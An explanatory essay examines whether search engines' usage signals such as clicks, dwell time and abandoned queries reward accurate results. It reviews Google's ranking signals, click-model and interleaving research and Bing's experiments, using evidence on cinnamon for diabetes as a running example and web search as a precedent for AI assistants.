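# Did clicks and user satisfaction reward accurate search results? Web search as a precedent for AI assistants

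## What search engines measure, and what rewarding accuracy would require

A web search engine takes a query, usually a few typed words, and returns a ranked list of web pages. For about two decades, the companies behind large engines such as Google and Microsoft's Bing have recorded which results people click, how long they stay on a page, whether they rephrase the query and whether they come back another day. Engineers use these records, known as usage signals, to judge the results and decide what to change.

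Companies that build AI assistants have similar records of how people react to answers, and can use them in the same way. These products are only a few years old, so it is hard to learn from them whether people's reactions favour true answers over false ones. Web search has a much longer record and, for health questions in particular, researchers have compared what searchers did with what the medical evidence supports.

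### How an engine finds, ranks and tests results

Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and copy the pages they find into a database called an index. When a query arrives, the engine selects candidate pages from the index, scores them and sorts them by score. The results page then shows the ranked links, each with a title and a short extract, and sometimes a ready-made answer above them.

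Part of Google's scoring method became public through the US government's antitrust case against the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) contains notes of a conversation in which Nayak explained ranking to an academic expert. Google uses more than 100 "raw signals", each a measurement of a page or of its fit to the query. Groups of them feed into top-level signals, which have the form

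T = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + …

where each r is a raw signal and each w its weight. The top-level signals together give one final score, and that score sets the order of the links. Because of the logarithm, a page that goes from 100 to 1,000 on some count gains no more than a page that goes from 10 to 100.

The signals measure different things. Google's traditional approach followed BM25, a formula that scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the page's length. A newer signal, RankEmbed, turns the query and the page into lists of numbers and compares them, so a page can match in meaning without sharing the exact words. PageRank, which dates from Google's early years, rates a page by the links that point to it and is now one part of a broader measure of page quality. Another signal, Navboost, counts clicks.

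Engineers keep revising these systems, and they test each revision first. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, in 2023 the company launched 4,781 changes and ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic and 719,326 tests with quality raters, outside workers who grade results by written guidelines. Google (2008) had already described both methods and explained that it had to work from samples because many millions of the queries it received each day were new.

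### Relevance, satisfaction, authority and correctness

A search result can be "good" in at least four ways. Relevance is how well a page matches the query's topic, whether or not the page is true. Satisfaction is the searcher's sense that they got what they needed. Authority is the source's standing, which an engine or a rater judges from reputation and expertise without checking each claim. Accuracy is agreement with the best available evidence.

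The query "Does cinnamon help diabetes?" illustrates the difference between what search engines measure and accuracy. The University of Waterloo lists it among the commonly searched treatment questions its researchers used in an experiment, and *Sweetly Improving Sugars?* (2022), a literature review, describes cinnamon as a very popular supplement among patients with diabetes.

Judging whether a page is accurate requires a reference answer to compare it with. On whether cinnamon helps treat diabetes, *Cinnamon for diabetes mellitus*, a 2012 Cochrane review by Leach and Kumar, covered ten randomised trials with 577 participants, who took an average of 2 grams a day for four to sixteen weeks. Cinnamon made no significant difference to HbA1c, a blood test that reflects sugar levels over the preceding months, and the results for fasting blood sugar were inconclusive. Most of the trials were weak,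 and Leach and Kumar found insufficient evidence to support using cinnamon. Natural Medicines, a reference service for clinicians, was slightly more favourable in 2019, concluding that about 1 gram a day of cassia, the common supermarket species, modestly lowers fasting blood sugar but has shown no effect on HbA1c. *Cinnamon*, a fact sheet from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health with no reference dated after August 2023, still describes the benefit as unclear, in part because trial reports often omit which species or part of the plant was tested. A fair short answer is that cinnamon has not been shown to control diabetes, may lower fasting blood sugar a little, and does not replace medication.

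Even this answer loses detail when a study reduces it to a label. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked participants whether each of ten treatments helps, does not help or is inconclusive. The labels came from two other researchers' reading of Cochrane reviews, and those researchers had judged each of the ten treatments helpful or unhelpful. The study therefore counted "inconclusive" as a wrong answer for cinnamon, although Cochrane's reviewers had described the evidence as insufficient. The label is defensible because the trials found no lasting benefit, but it leaves out the reviewers' uncertainty.

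The same experiment varied the correctness of search results while keeping them all relevant. Every results page held ten links about the treatment, with eight correct on some pages and eight incorrect on others. A word-matching formula can do little to distinguish correct results from incorrect ones, since "cinnamon controls diabetes" and "cinnamon does not control diabetes" contain nearly the same words.

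The table compares five pages on each of the four notions. The shop, the diet guide and the forum post are invented, and the other two pages are real.

| Page | Relevance | Satisfaction | Authority | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement shop: "Cinnamon reverses diabetes" | High | Likely for a hopeful reader | Low | No |
| Hospital guide to diet in diabetes, silent on cinnamon | Low | Unlikely | High | Yes, on its own subject |
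| NCCIH fact sheet: benefit "unclear" | High | Doubtful for anyone who wanted a yes or no | High | Yes |
| Anonymous forum post that summarises the Cochrane review faithfully | High | Varies | Low | Yes |
| Cleveland Clinic article | High | Likely | High | Depends how far the reader gets |

The last row needs explanation. Cleveland Clinic's *Can Taking Cinnamon Supplements Lower Your Blood Sugar?* comes from a respected academic hospital. Its subtitle says some studies find benefits for people with diabetes, but the text says results are still unclear. Someone who reads only the subtitle will come away with a more favorable view of cinnamon than someone who reads on. NCCIH has described the evidence in two different ways. Its fact sheet uses the word "unclear", but one of its newsletters, *Seasonal Herbs and Spices*, says studies "have not found cinnamon supplements to be helpful" for blood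 sugar. Both texts have the same authority, so authority can't determine which one describes the evidence better.

Websites can also manufacture authority when an engine measures it by links. Nayak recalled content farms, large sites that advertisers filled with useless pages to draw search traffic and show ads. One of Google's signals judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, and engineers had to develop new signals to promote better material.

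Unlike the other three notions, satisfaction depends on who is reading. Someone who already takes cinnamon may be pleased by the shop's page and irritated by the fact sheet. *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), a study of yes-or-no health questions, treats this as a design problem for ranking, because the page that satisfies searchers by confirming what they believe may not be the page that gives them an accurate answer.

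### What a searcher can find out, and when

Economists describe this difficulty using a distinction that Nelson drew in 1970 and restated in *Advertising as Information* (1974). Buyers can judge a product's search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting it before they pay. ("Search" here means shopping around, not using a search engine.) They can judge its experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, only by using it. Sellers can therefore mislead buyers more easily about experience qualities. A customer sees at once that a dress is not as advertised, but she discovers bad tuna only after buying a tin, and her main power over the maker is to refuse to buy another.

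Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is a standard example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether the mechanic had to replace the part (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*). Economists have since used the term in two senses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the first, buyers, like the driver, feel the benefit of what they get but do not know what they needed. In the second, judging what they got is expensive even afterwards, as with food sold as organic. The second sense matters most for the truth of a search result.

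Three queries show the range:

- A shop's opening hours come closest to a search quality. The searcher can compare the result with the shop's own site, or telephone, before setting out. Anyone who skips that check finds out at the door, which makes the answer an experience quality for that person.
- A software fix is an experience quality. The searcher applies it and the error message disappears or it doesn't, often within minutes. A fix that also opens a security hole has a credence side that the user may never notice.
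- A treatment's efficacy is largely a credence quality. A person who takes cinnamon and sees a lower blood sugar reading cannot know whether the cinnamon, a change of diet or ordinary variation brought it down. If ten trials with 577 people left the effect on fasting sugar inconclusive, one patient with a glucose meter will not settle it.

Some medicines are also experience goods. Nelson's own example was a remedy for upset stomachs, whose relief the buyer feels (or at least believes she feels).

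In laboratory markets, the effect of competition depends on the type of quality. Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 people on a credence good, where sellers knew what each buyer needed but buyers did not. The market barely improved when buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. When buyers could choose among several sellers, prices fell and trade rose, but efficiency improved only if a rule obliged sellers to provide sufficient quality. Without one, sellers often provided too little. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, used an experience good. In those, reputation improved what sellers provided, and competition improved it further. Neither design fits search engines well, because they charge searchers nothing and their operators often don't know the right answer. The experiments are a reason to keep the kinds of query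 separate, but they don't estimate how search engines behave.

### Three routes from behaviour to results

Google can use clicks as one input to ranking. According to Nayak, its Navboost system records how often users click a page for a given query, by location and type of device, over the most recent 13 months. If people who ask about cinnamon keep choosing the supplement shop, Navboost can raise the shop's page for the next person who asks. Nayak said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and "a poor proxy for enhancing user experience". Clicks are also subject to position bias, the tendency of users to click results higher on the page, and there are no clicks to count for a query that nobody has typed before.

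Search engines can also use behaviour to test changes. Google usually starts by turning on a new feature for 0.1% of people and comparing them with a control group, a method known as an A/B test. It examines many metrics, including what people click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click. In describing its 2019 experiments, Google said it looked at whether people clicked or tapped on the new feature or whether most scrolled past it. Each metric needs interpreting. For example, searchers may abandon a query because they gave up or because they found the answer on the results page. A test also combines many kinds of query, so a change that improves answers about opening hours but worsens answers about medical treatments can still improve the overall result if queries about opening hours are common enough. Engineers and analysts review the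 metrics together with the raters' judgements before Google launches a change.

The remaining way for searchers to reward accuracy is through their choice of engine, which corresponds to Nelson's repeat purchase. Those who feel badly served can switch, and the engine then loses part of the audience that advertisers pay for. But searchers judge the service as a whole, and they first have to discover that it failed them. Pogacar and colleagues recount the case of Wei Zexi, a Chinese student with a rare cancer who found a hospital offering an experimental treatment through the search engine Baidu, apparently from an advertisement. His family reportedly paid 200,000 yuan. The treatment did not help, and he found out only through a friend who used Google outside China that no scientific evidence supported it. He denounced Baidu in a web post shortly before his death in 2016.

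### The argument in four premises

By any of these routes, the claim that user behaviour rewards accurate answers, and will do so for AI, depends on four premises:

1. Users can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.
2. Their behaviour shows it.
3. The companies change the system to follow that behaviour.
4. The same holds for AI assistants.

Clicks might reward accuracy even if only a well-informed minority of users can tell correct results from incorrect ones, provided that this minority clicks differently from everyone else and the majority's clicks do not outweigh theirs. Users might also favour correct pages by judging the source instead of the claim. A reader who cannot assess a claim about cinnamon may still recognise a medical institute, and if such institutes are usually right, a preference for them would favour correct pages.

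Whether users' behaviour shows what they know depends partly on when they learn it. If someone realises after three months that a remedy did nothing, the search engine still has a record of a click and perhaps a long visit that suggests satisfaction. The discovery can affect the person's later queries or choice of engine, but it doesn't change that record.

Search engines use raters' grades and measures of page quality in the same decisions as clicks, so an engine could become more accurate even if its usage signals favoured less accurate pages. Better results over the years would therefore not be enough to show that users' behaviour had produced them. Showing that would require evidence that clicks, long visits or loyalty favour correct pages over incorrect ones when both are available.

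A search results page lets users compare ten sources, some of which may disagree. An AI assistant typically gives one composed answer, so a user who doubts it has to look for other sources.

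## Clicks as a measure of what searchers want

Searchers rarely tell an engine whether a result helped them, but an engine can record their clicks at almost no cost. In his 2002 paper *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims proposed using those clicks to train an engine's ranking. Earlier methods for learning a ranking were difficult and expensive to apply because they usually needed experts to judge pages for each query.

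Joachims argued that counting each click as a vote for the page fails because people choose only among the results they see. A page at rank 10,000 gets practically no clicks, even if it is the most relevant page on the web. He cited figures from LASER, a search engine for Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages, which had used three ranking methods. People who judged the three rankings found substantial differences in quality, but the average rank of the links users clicked was almost the same for each, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. Users apparently picked the most promising links near the top of whatever list they got.

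Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons between results. Suppose a searcher clicks results 1, 3 and 7. If she read the list from the top, she saw result 2 and skipped it before clicking result 3, so she probably found 3 more relevant than 2. By the same reasoning, she preferred result 7 to results 2, 4, 5 and 6. Her clicks don't show how result 1 compares with result 3, or whether any of the results was good.

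His algorithm turns each comparison into a condition on the ranking formula:

w · f(q, d₃) > w · f(q, d₂)

Here f(q, d) is a list of measurements of page d for query q, such as how closely its title matches the query, and w is a list with one weight for each measurement. Real clicks contain contradictions, so the algorithm looks for weights that violate the conditions as little as possible.

Joachims tried this on Striver, a search engine he built that combined results from Google and four other search engines. About 20 researchers and students in an AI group at the University of Dortmund used it, and he trained its ranking on their clicks from 260 queries. He then mixed the trained ranking with Google's in a single list to compare how many clicks each received. The trained ranking got more clicks on 29 queries and Google's on 13, while the other 46 ended in a tie or without a click. Training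 on this small group's clicks therefore produced a ranking that better fit the same group's preferences, but nobody checked whether the pages' claims were accurate.

### What searchers did when the order changed

The comparison rule works only if people read from the top and knowingly skip results. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tested this by recording where searchers looked, and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) extended the analysis. In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. Five required finding a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five required finding a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain.

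For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students. A server between the browser and Google showed one group the results in Google's order, swapped the top two for another group and reversed the whole list for a third. None of the participants suspected any manipulation. The eye tracker produced usable recordings for 16 of them. Five other people then judged the captions (the title, snippet and address shown for each result), ranking them by how promising they looked. They saw the captions in random order, so Google's ranking could not influence them.

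Searchers mostly read the results from top to bottom. Before clicking the third result, first-phase participants had looked at the second caption 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. Overall, they looked at the first and second captions about equally often but clicked the first far more. One explanation is that Google's first result is usually the better one. To test this, the researchers took the cases in which a student clicked only one of the top two results and compared that choice with the judges' view of which caption was more relevant.

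| Order shown | Better caption first: clicks on it / on the other | Better caption second: clicks on it / on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Google's order | 19 / 1 | 2 / 5 |
| Top two swapped | 15 / 1 | 7 / 10 |

With Google's order, the better caption got 19 of 20 clicks when it came first and 2 of 7 when it came second. The swapped order produced the same pattern. In each condition, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Joachims and colleagues suggest that the students trusted Google to put the best result first, an effect known as trust bias. A simpler explanation for some of the pattern may be that many students stopped at the first result that seemed good enough. First-phase participants who clicked the top result had looked at the second caption beforehand only 57% of the time.

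Relevance still affected what students clicked. When the researchers reversed the list, the average rank of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But the judges had ranked the captions on each page from most to least relevant, and the average position of a clicked caption in that ranking slipped from 2.10 to 2.45, so a click on a reversed page indicated a less relevant result, on average, than a click on a normal one. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, largely the same team, reported that students examined the worsened rankings more closely but still did less well. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, similarly found that when they placed the result people needed low on the first page, people searched for longer and found it less often.

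Trust in Google may have declined since. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany and the same three orders. Position still had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance now had more influence on what they clicked. The rating method could explain part of this difference, because the German participants rated the captions themselves after finishing each task, and people may rate a caption higher when they have just chosen it. The study is also too small, with 25 people divided among three groups, to establish how much trust has changed.

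In the first phase, the preferences that Joachims and colleagues derived from clicks using the comparison rule matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would have matched 50% of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the match rate.

Another rule assumed that a clicked result was more relevant than the next one down if the searcher had not clicked that one too. This matched the judges 84.1% of the time in the first phase, but that figure makes the rule look better than it is. A person who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored 62.4%, because Google's order was already fairly good. Preferences of this kind mostly confirm the ranking that produced them. The rule that compares a click with skipped results above it records only cases where the searcher departed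 from the engine's order, so an engine can learn more from it.

### Correcting click rates for position

Engineers can also adjust click rates for rank. In the simplest model, a searcher clicks a result only if she looks at its caption and the caption appeals to her.

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(attractive once examined)

Suppose 20% of searchers click the result at rank 1 and 10% click the result at rank 3. If everyone looks at rank 1 but only 40% look at rank 3, then

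- the result at rank 1 has an attractiveness of 0.20 / 1.0 = 0.20;
- the result at rank 3 has an attractiveness of 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25.

The lower result got half as many clicks but appealed to a larger share of the people who saw it, so an engine that ranks by attractiveness would move it up.

A search engine can estimate the effect of rank without eye trackers by showing the same result at different ranks to randomly chosen people. Suppose 20% of searchers click a result at rank 1 and 8% click it at rank 3. Because only its rank has changed, the ratio of 0.4 can serve as an estimate of how often searchers look at rank 3 relative to rank 1. This method deliberately gives some people a worse list. It also provides little evidence about low ranks. If 1% of searchers look at a result and a quarter of those click, 10,000 searches produce only 25 clicks.

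The model assumes that rank doesn't affect whether people click a caption once they have read it, but trust bias means that it does. If trust makes people 1.5 times as likely to click a caption they have read at rank 1, the result in the example has a true attractiveness of about 0.13 instead of 0.20. Showing the same result at different ranks measures the combined effect of examination and trust. Dividing by the measured ratio removes both effects only if trust raises clicks on strong and weak captions in the same proportion. If trust mainly adds clicks to weak captions, using a single ratio for each rank will overestimate their attractiveness.

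In the reversed lists, searchers settled for less relevant captions when the better ones were hard to reach, so a caption's measured attractiveness depends partly on the captions around it. An attractiveness of 0.25 among poor results therefore indicates less relevance than 0.25 among good ones.

### Captions and familiar sites

Once an engine has removed the effect of rank, clicks reflect the appeal of the caption. Part of that appeal comes from relevance, because a title that repeats the words of a query often belongs to a page on the topic. In Striver, the match between query and title had the largest weight of any feature, 0.60, compared with 0.48 for appearing in Google's top ten. But website owners write their own titles, so the invented supplement shop can put "cinnamon" and "diabetes" in its title as easily as a hospital can.

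In the second phase of the Cornell study, Joachims and colleagues also asked judges to rank the full pages. Preferences based on clicks matched judgements of the captions 83.1% of the time and judgements of the pages 78.2% of the time. The difference is small, so for these ten questions the caption was usually a fair guide to the page's relevance.

When a student clicked two results for the same query, the later click went to the caption that judges preferred in only 46.9% of cases, about what chance would give, but to the page they preferred in 64.3%. The samples were too small for this difference to be statistically significant. The researchers attribute it to students clicking a promising caption, being disappointed by the page, and going back to try another result. If they are right, students learned something about a page's relevance by opening it that they had not learned from its caption.

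Searchers also respond to the address in a result's caption. Domain bias is the tendency to prefer a result because of the site it comes from, apart from its title and snippet. Researchers have to measure it by showing people the same title and snippet under different addresses, because ordinary logs don't separate a site's appeal from its rank and the quality of its pages. A study of millions of Yahoo queries, cited by Schultheiß and colleagues, found that about 10,000 websites received roughly 80% of clicks on results. Strong domain bias could explain that figure, but so could those sites having most of the useful pages and the highest ranks.

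Striver learned preferences for sites from clicks alone. It gave positive weight to CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, which Joachims considered natural for a group that often searched for scientific material. It gave negative weight to Finnish sites and to the domain of a technical university in Braunschweig. Some of these weights may be noise, since Striver was trained on 260 queries. The method also can't distinguish a site the group found unreliable from one it had no use for.

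### Mixing two rankings in one list

Joachims's test against Google used interleaving, which compares two rankings without estimating how much each rank affects clicks. The engine merges both rankings into one list, gives each the same chance at the prominent places and counts how many clicked results came from each. In a post on Bing's blog, the Microsoft researchers Craswell and Radlinski say that interleaving reaches a conclusion with fewer searches than an ordinary A/B test, because each searcher compares the rankings directly, and that nobody gets a list made up only of a failed experiment's results.

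*Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) used a version that works like two captains picking teams. For the cinnamon query, ranking A might list the NCCIH fact sheet, the Cleveland Clinic article and the forum post, in that order, while ranking B lists the supplement shop, the fact sheet and the hospital's diet guide.

1. A coin toss lets B pick first, and it picks the shop.
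2. A picks its best result that is not yet on the list, the fact sheet.
3. The teams are level, so another toss decides who goes next. A wins and picks the clinic's article.
4. B picks next. Its second choice, the fact sheet, is already on the list, so it picks the diet guide.

The searcher sees one ordinary list and doesn't know which ranking supplied each result. If she clicks only the shop, B wins this search. If she clicks both the shop and the clinic's article, the search is a tie and does not count. Over many searches, the coin tosses even out the advantage of coming first.

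Radlinski and Craswell compared interleaving with trained judges on five pairs of rankings from Bing's development. The judges graded the top ten results for about 12,000 queries on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". The researchers combined the grades into a score called NDCG, which adds up

(2^g − 1) / log(j + 1)

for the first five results, where g is a result's grade and j its rank, and divides the sum by the best total possible for that query. High grades near the top of the list count most. For most of the pairs, the researchers also collected about 220,000 searches with clicks from ordinary users.

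The two methods largely agreed. Across the five pairs, the size of the difference in NDCG correlated at 0.88 with the size of the preference in clicks, and at 0.91 when every query counted equally regardless of how often people typed it. About 50,000 searches with clicks were as reliable for comparing two versions as 5,000 judged queries. However, five pairs are very few for a correlation, and two other scores based on the same judges' grades had weaker correlations of 0.66 to 0.78, none of them statistically significant. For one pair, clicks favoured the version that its developers had expected to be worse, while the difference in NDCG was almost zero.

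The preferences were slight. Even in the pair with the largest difference, the better ranking won only about 51.4% of the searches that were not ties, partly because the two rankings often had the same top result. In an earlier study that Radlinski and Craswell summarise, three other click measures (time to the first click, the rank of the click and the share of searches without a click) did not reliably identify the better ranking, even when the difference in quality was large.

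This is good evidence that clicks, counted fairly, measure relevance about as well as trained judges do, and sometimes better. In their blog post, Craswell and Radlinski give the example "florida songs", which could mean songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. The searcher knows which they meant, but a judge has to guess. However, the judges in the 2010 comparison were also grading relevance, so we can learn little from their agreement with the clicks about whether either method favoured true pages. In *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development*, a tutorial from the Russian search company Yandex, Budylin, Drutsa and colleagues (2018) write that a good metric should move in the same direction as users' experience and detect small changes. A metric can meet both requirements without tracking how accurate the results are.

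### What a perfect correction would recover

Even if a search engine could correct perfectly for rank, trust and neighbouring results, it would measure only what share of searchers would click each result after reading its caption. Searchers choose before they see the page, so its accuracy can affect their choice only through the caption or what they already know. If the Cleveland Clinic article appeared with its hopeful subtitle as the snippet, it would attract the same clicks whether the text below called the evidence unclear or conclusive. More data would give a more precise estimate of how attractive the result is, but not a better measure of its accuracy.

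The natural reply is that captions and familiar addresses carry some information about reliability. A simple calculation with invented numbers supports it. Take 100 pages about a remedy. Fifty come from well-known medical sites, and 40 of those are correct. The other fifty come from unknown sites, and 25 of those are correct. Searchers know nothing about the remedy, but they click 30% of the captions they read from well-known sites and 20% of the rest. The average attractiveness is then

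- correct pages: (40 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.20) / 65 ≈ 0.26;
- incorrect pages: (10 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.20) / 35 ≈ 0.23.

Clicks favour the correct pages even though no searcher has judged any claim. But the advantage is small, and it comes entirely from the choice of site. An incorrect page on a well-known site gets clicks from 30% of the people who read its caption, compared with 20% for a correct page on an unknown site. If incorrect pages have more promising captions, and this adds just five percentage points to their click rate, their average rises to 28% and clicks favour them instead. This is a realistic worry for health questions, because searchers tend to prefer captions that answer "yes".

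Experience at Bing suggests that searchers' preference for reliable sites is often too weak to rely on. Craswell and Radlinski say that click experiments have difficulty detecting subtle problems with page quality, and that Bing pays trained experts to find them. Their example is two pages with the same information, one from the "National Institute of Health" and the other from an abandoned health blog with a single entry. A click experiment should easily pick out the first page if searchers strongly favour established medical sites. Craswell and Radlinski give no figures, and because both pages contain the same information, the example concerns authority rather than accuracy, but it is a case in which the address should have helped searchers most.

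Searchers also treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, according to research that Schultheiß and colleagues review. This trust can help them when the engine has ranked the pages well for other reasons. But if the engine counts the resulting clicks in a page's favour without correcting for trust, it counts its own earlier ranking as independent support from searchers.

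## Dwell time, satisfied clicks and return visits

What a searcher does after a click may show whether the page helped her, which the click itself cannot. Engineers therefore began to look at dwell time, which is how long a searcher stays on a clicked page before returning to the results. They also looked at whether she reworded the query and which click was her last. A satisfied click is one that engineers count as a success, usually because the dwell time was 30 seconds or more, or because it was the last click of the session.

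These signs can conflict. Suppose someone looks up an error message from her printer and clicks three results:

| Result | Time until her next action | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 seconds | Goes back and clicks B |
| B | 2 minutes | Adds "Windows 11" to the query |
| C | None recorded | Nothing more |

Result A looks like a failure. B passes the 30-second test, but the user then rephrased her query, which suggests the page hadn't solved her problem. C gets credit as the last click, although the engine can't detect whether the printer now works or she gave up and asked a colleague.

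Researchers had to ask searchers how satisfied they were to learn which behaviours were reliable signs of satisfaction. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005) built a web browser that recorded what people did and asked them to rate the pages they visited and their search sessions overall. They collected the data in a workplace so that the results would apply more widely. They trained statistical models to predict the ratings from the behaviour. One type, the decision tree, sorts cases by a series of simple questions, such as whether the person stayed on a page longer than a certain time.

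Fox and colleagues found that people's behaviour was associated with their satisfaction ratings. The best models for single pages combined clicks, time spent, and how the person left the page or ended the session. Recurring sequences of actions could also help predict satisfaction with a whole session. The ratings didn't measure whether the pages were accurate. Soon afterwards, Agichtein, Brill and Dumais reported in *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* that adding behaviour data to a ranking system significantly improved the order of the top results. Their evaluation covered 3,000 queries and 12 million user interactions.

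### The 30-second rule

Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, trace the 30-second threshold to Fox and colleagues and call it a crude estimate. In one example from a large search engine's logs, a person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a page that was hard to read. In another, a person looking for what to serve with chicken parmesan spent 19 seconds on an easy page. Judges who reviewed the searches decided that the first click had failed and the second had succeeded, the opposite of what the threshold implies. Kim and colleagues found that the time a satisfied reader needs depends on the page's topic, length and reading level.

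Dwell time is also hard to measure. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper, compared three measures. The search engine can record the time from the click to the searcher's next action at the engine, but this includes any time she spends on email in between, and it gives no dwell time if she never returns. Software in the browser can time either the visit to the clicked page alone or the whole trail, meaning that page and any others she reaches from it by following links. For one search for "Garfield", the engine recorded 145 seconds and the browser 40.

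The researchers took clicks from people who had agreed to share data through a Bing toolbar and asked judges whether each click would have satisfied the searcher. The judges saw the query, the page and the queries before and after, but not the times. They marked 82.8% of clicks as satisfied. For the test, the researchers discarded enough satisfied clicks to leave 3,204 clicks, half satisfied and half not, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

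| What the clock measured | Average, satisfied clicks | Average, dissatisfied clicks | Clicks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the clicked page | 72 seconds | 68 seconds | 50.9% |
| Time until the next action at the engine | 265 seconds | 179 seconds | 56.8% |
| Time on the whole trail | 287 seconds | 155 seconds | 60.1% |

Time on the clicked page was almost useless by itself. The classifier could choose its own cut-offs, so a fixed limit of 30 seconds would probably not have done much better. Using all three times, it classified 67.2% of clicks correctly. Using only features of the query, such as its length and how rare its words were, it classified 63.4% correctly, and combining these features with the three times raised accuracy to 75.2%. The judges may have made some of the remaining errors, because they were estimating other people's satisfaction, whereas Fox and colleagues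 had asked the searchers themselves.

A weak signal can still be useful if an engine averages it over thousands of visits, because random errors cancel out. But some of the errors in dwell time aren't random. Readers need more time for long or difficult pages, so a fixed threshold favours those pages whether or not they are accurate.

Rephrased queries can also help identify failures. Kim and colleagues needed far more examples than judges could label, so they took 104,000 clicks from the logs and labeled a click dissatisfied if the searcher then reworded the query. They called this crude too, but training on these labels improved their predictions of the judges' decisions. Some satisfied clicks can be mislabeled this way, since someone who reads a good page about cinnamon and then searches for "cinnamon diabetes dose" may be following up on what she learned.

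### Searches that end without a click

All of these measures begin with a click, but people can find some answers on the results page itself. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, studied abandoned Google queries, those followed by no click or further query within 24 hours. They called an abandonment good if the results page had met the person's need, as when someone searched for "1 USD in GBP" and the exchange rate appeared on the page.

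The researchers sampled several thousand abandoned queries from the United States, Japan and China in the autumn of 2008. They judged from the wording of each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. In the United States, such a page could have answered 54.8% of abandoned queries on phones and 31.8% on computers. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for computers in Japan. These figures are upper limits on the share of abandoned queries that were actually answered. The pages Google had returned clearly or possibly answered about 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. Google's page did not give the taxi fare into New York from LaGuardia airport, for example.

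An engine that counts every abandoned search as a failure would penalise answers shown on the results page, while one that counts them all as successes would reward results so poor that people gave up. *Leaving So Soon* (2012), which used a survey and asked searchers for their reasons as they abandoned a search, found that satisfaction was a common reason but that one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction. More abandonment need not mean happier users. In a randomised study of 1,065 people, described in PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8% in first randomized study*, Google's AI-written summaries increased searches without a click by 34.5% but did not measurably improve users' ratings of their experience.

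In good abandonment, the searcher finds an answer on the results page and leaves without clicking, so there isn't even the little evidence that a page visit can provide. Li and colleagues could not tell whether searchers were satisfied, let alone whether they had received a correct answer. If a results page shows a shop's outdated opening hours, the searcher reads them and closes the browser just as she would if they were correct.

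### The Bing bug

Microsoft's executives had two main long-term goals for Bing: a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug caused Bing to show very poor results. The number of distinct queries per user (excluding any repeat of the user's previous query within half an hour) rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. These were the measures closest to the executives' goals, so the bug looked like a large improvement.

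People who couldn't find what they wanted typed more queries. They also clicked more ads, because these now looked relevant compared with the ordinary links around them. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money at first, but gradually loses customers. They write that if short-term queries and revenue were the right targets, Bing would degrade its results on purpose.

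They explained the problem by breaking the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an invented example, 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20,000 queries in total. A bug then makes the results so bad that people need 2.3 queries per session, and they come back a little less often, for 9.6 sessions a month. Total queries rise by about 10%, to 22,080, even though sessions per person, the part of the total that reflects loyalty, have fallen.

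In an A/B test, the number of users can't measure success, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it can rise when people are struggling and fall when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues would like people to complete each task with as few queries as possible, but a search engine can't easily tell where one task ends and another begins. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its main criterion for judging experiments, assuming that satisfied people come back more often.

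The bug is strong evidence that queries and revenue can rise when search results get worse. It is weaker evidence for the alternative, sessions per user, because Kohavi and colleagues give no figure for it. They say only that the poor results made for an obviously worse search experience. The case doesn't concern pages that looked good but were false.

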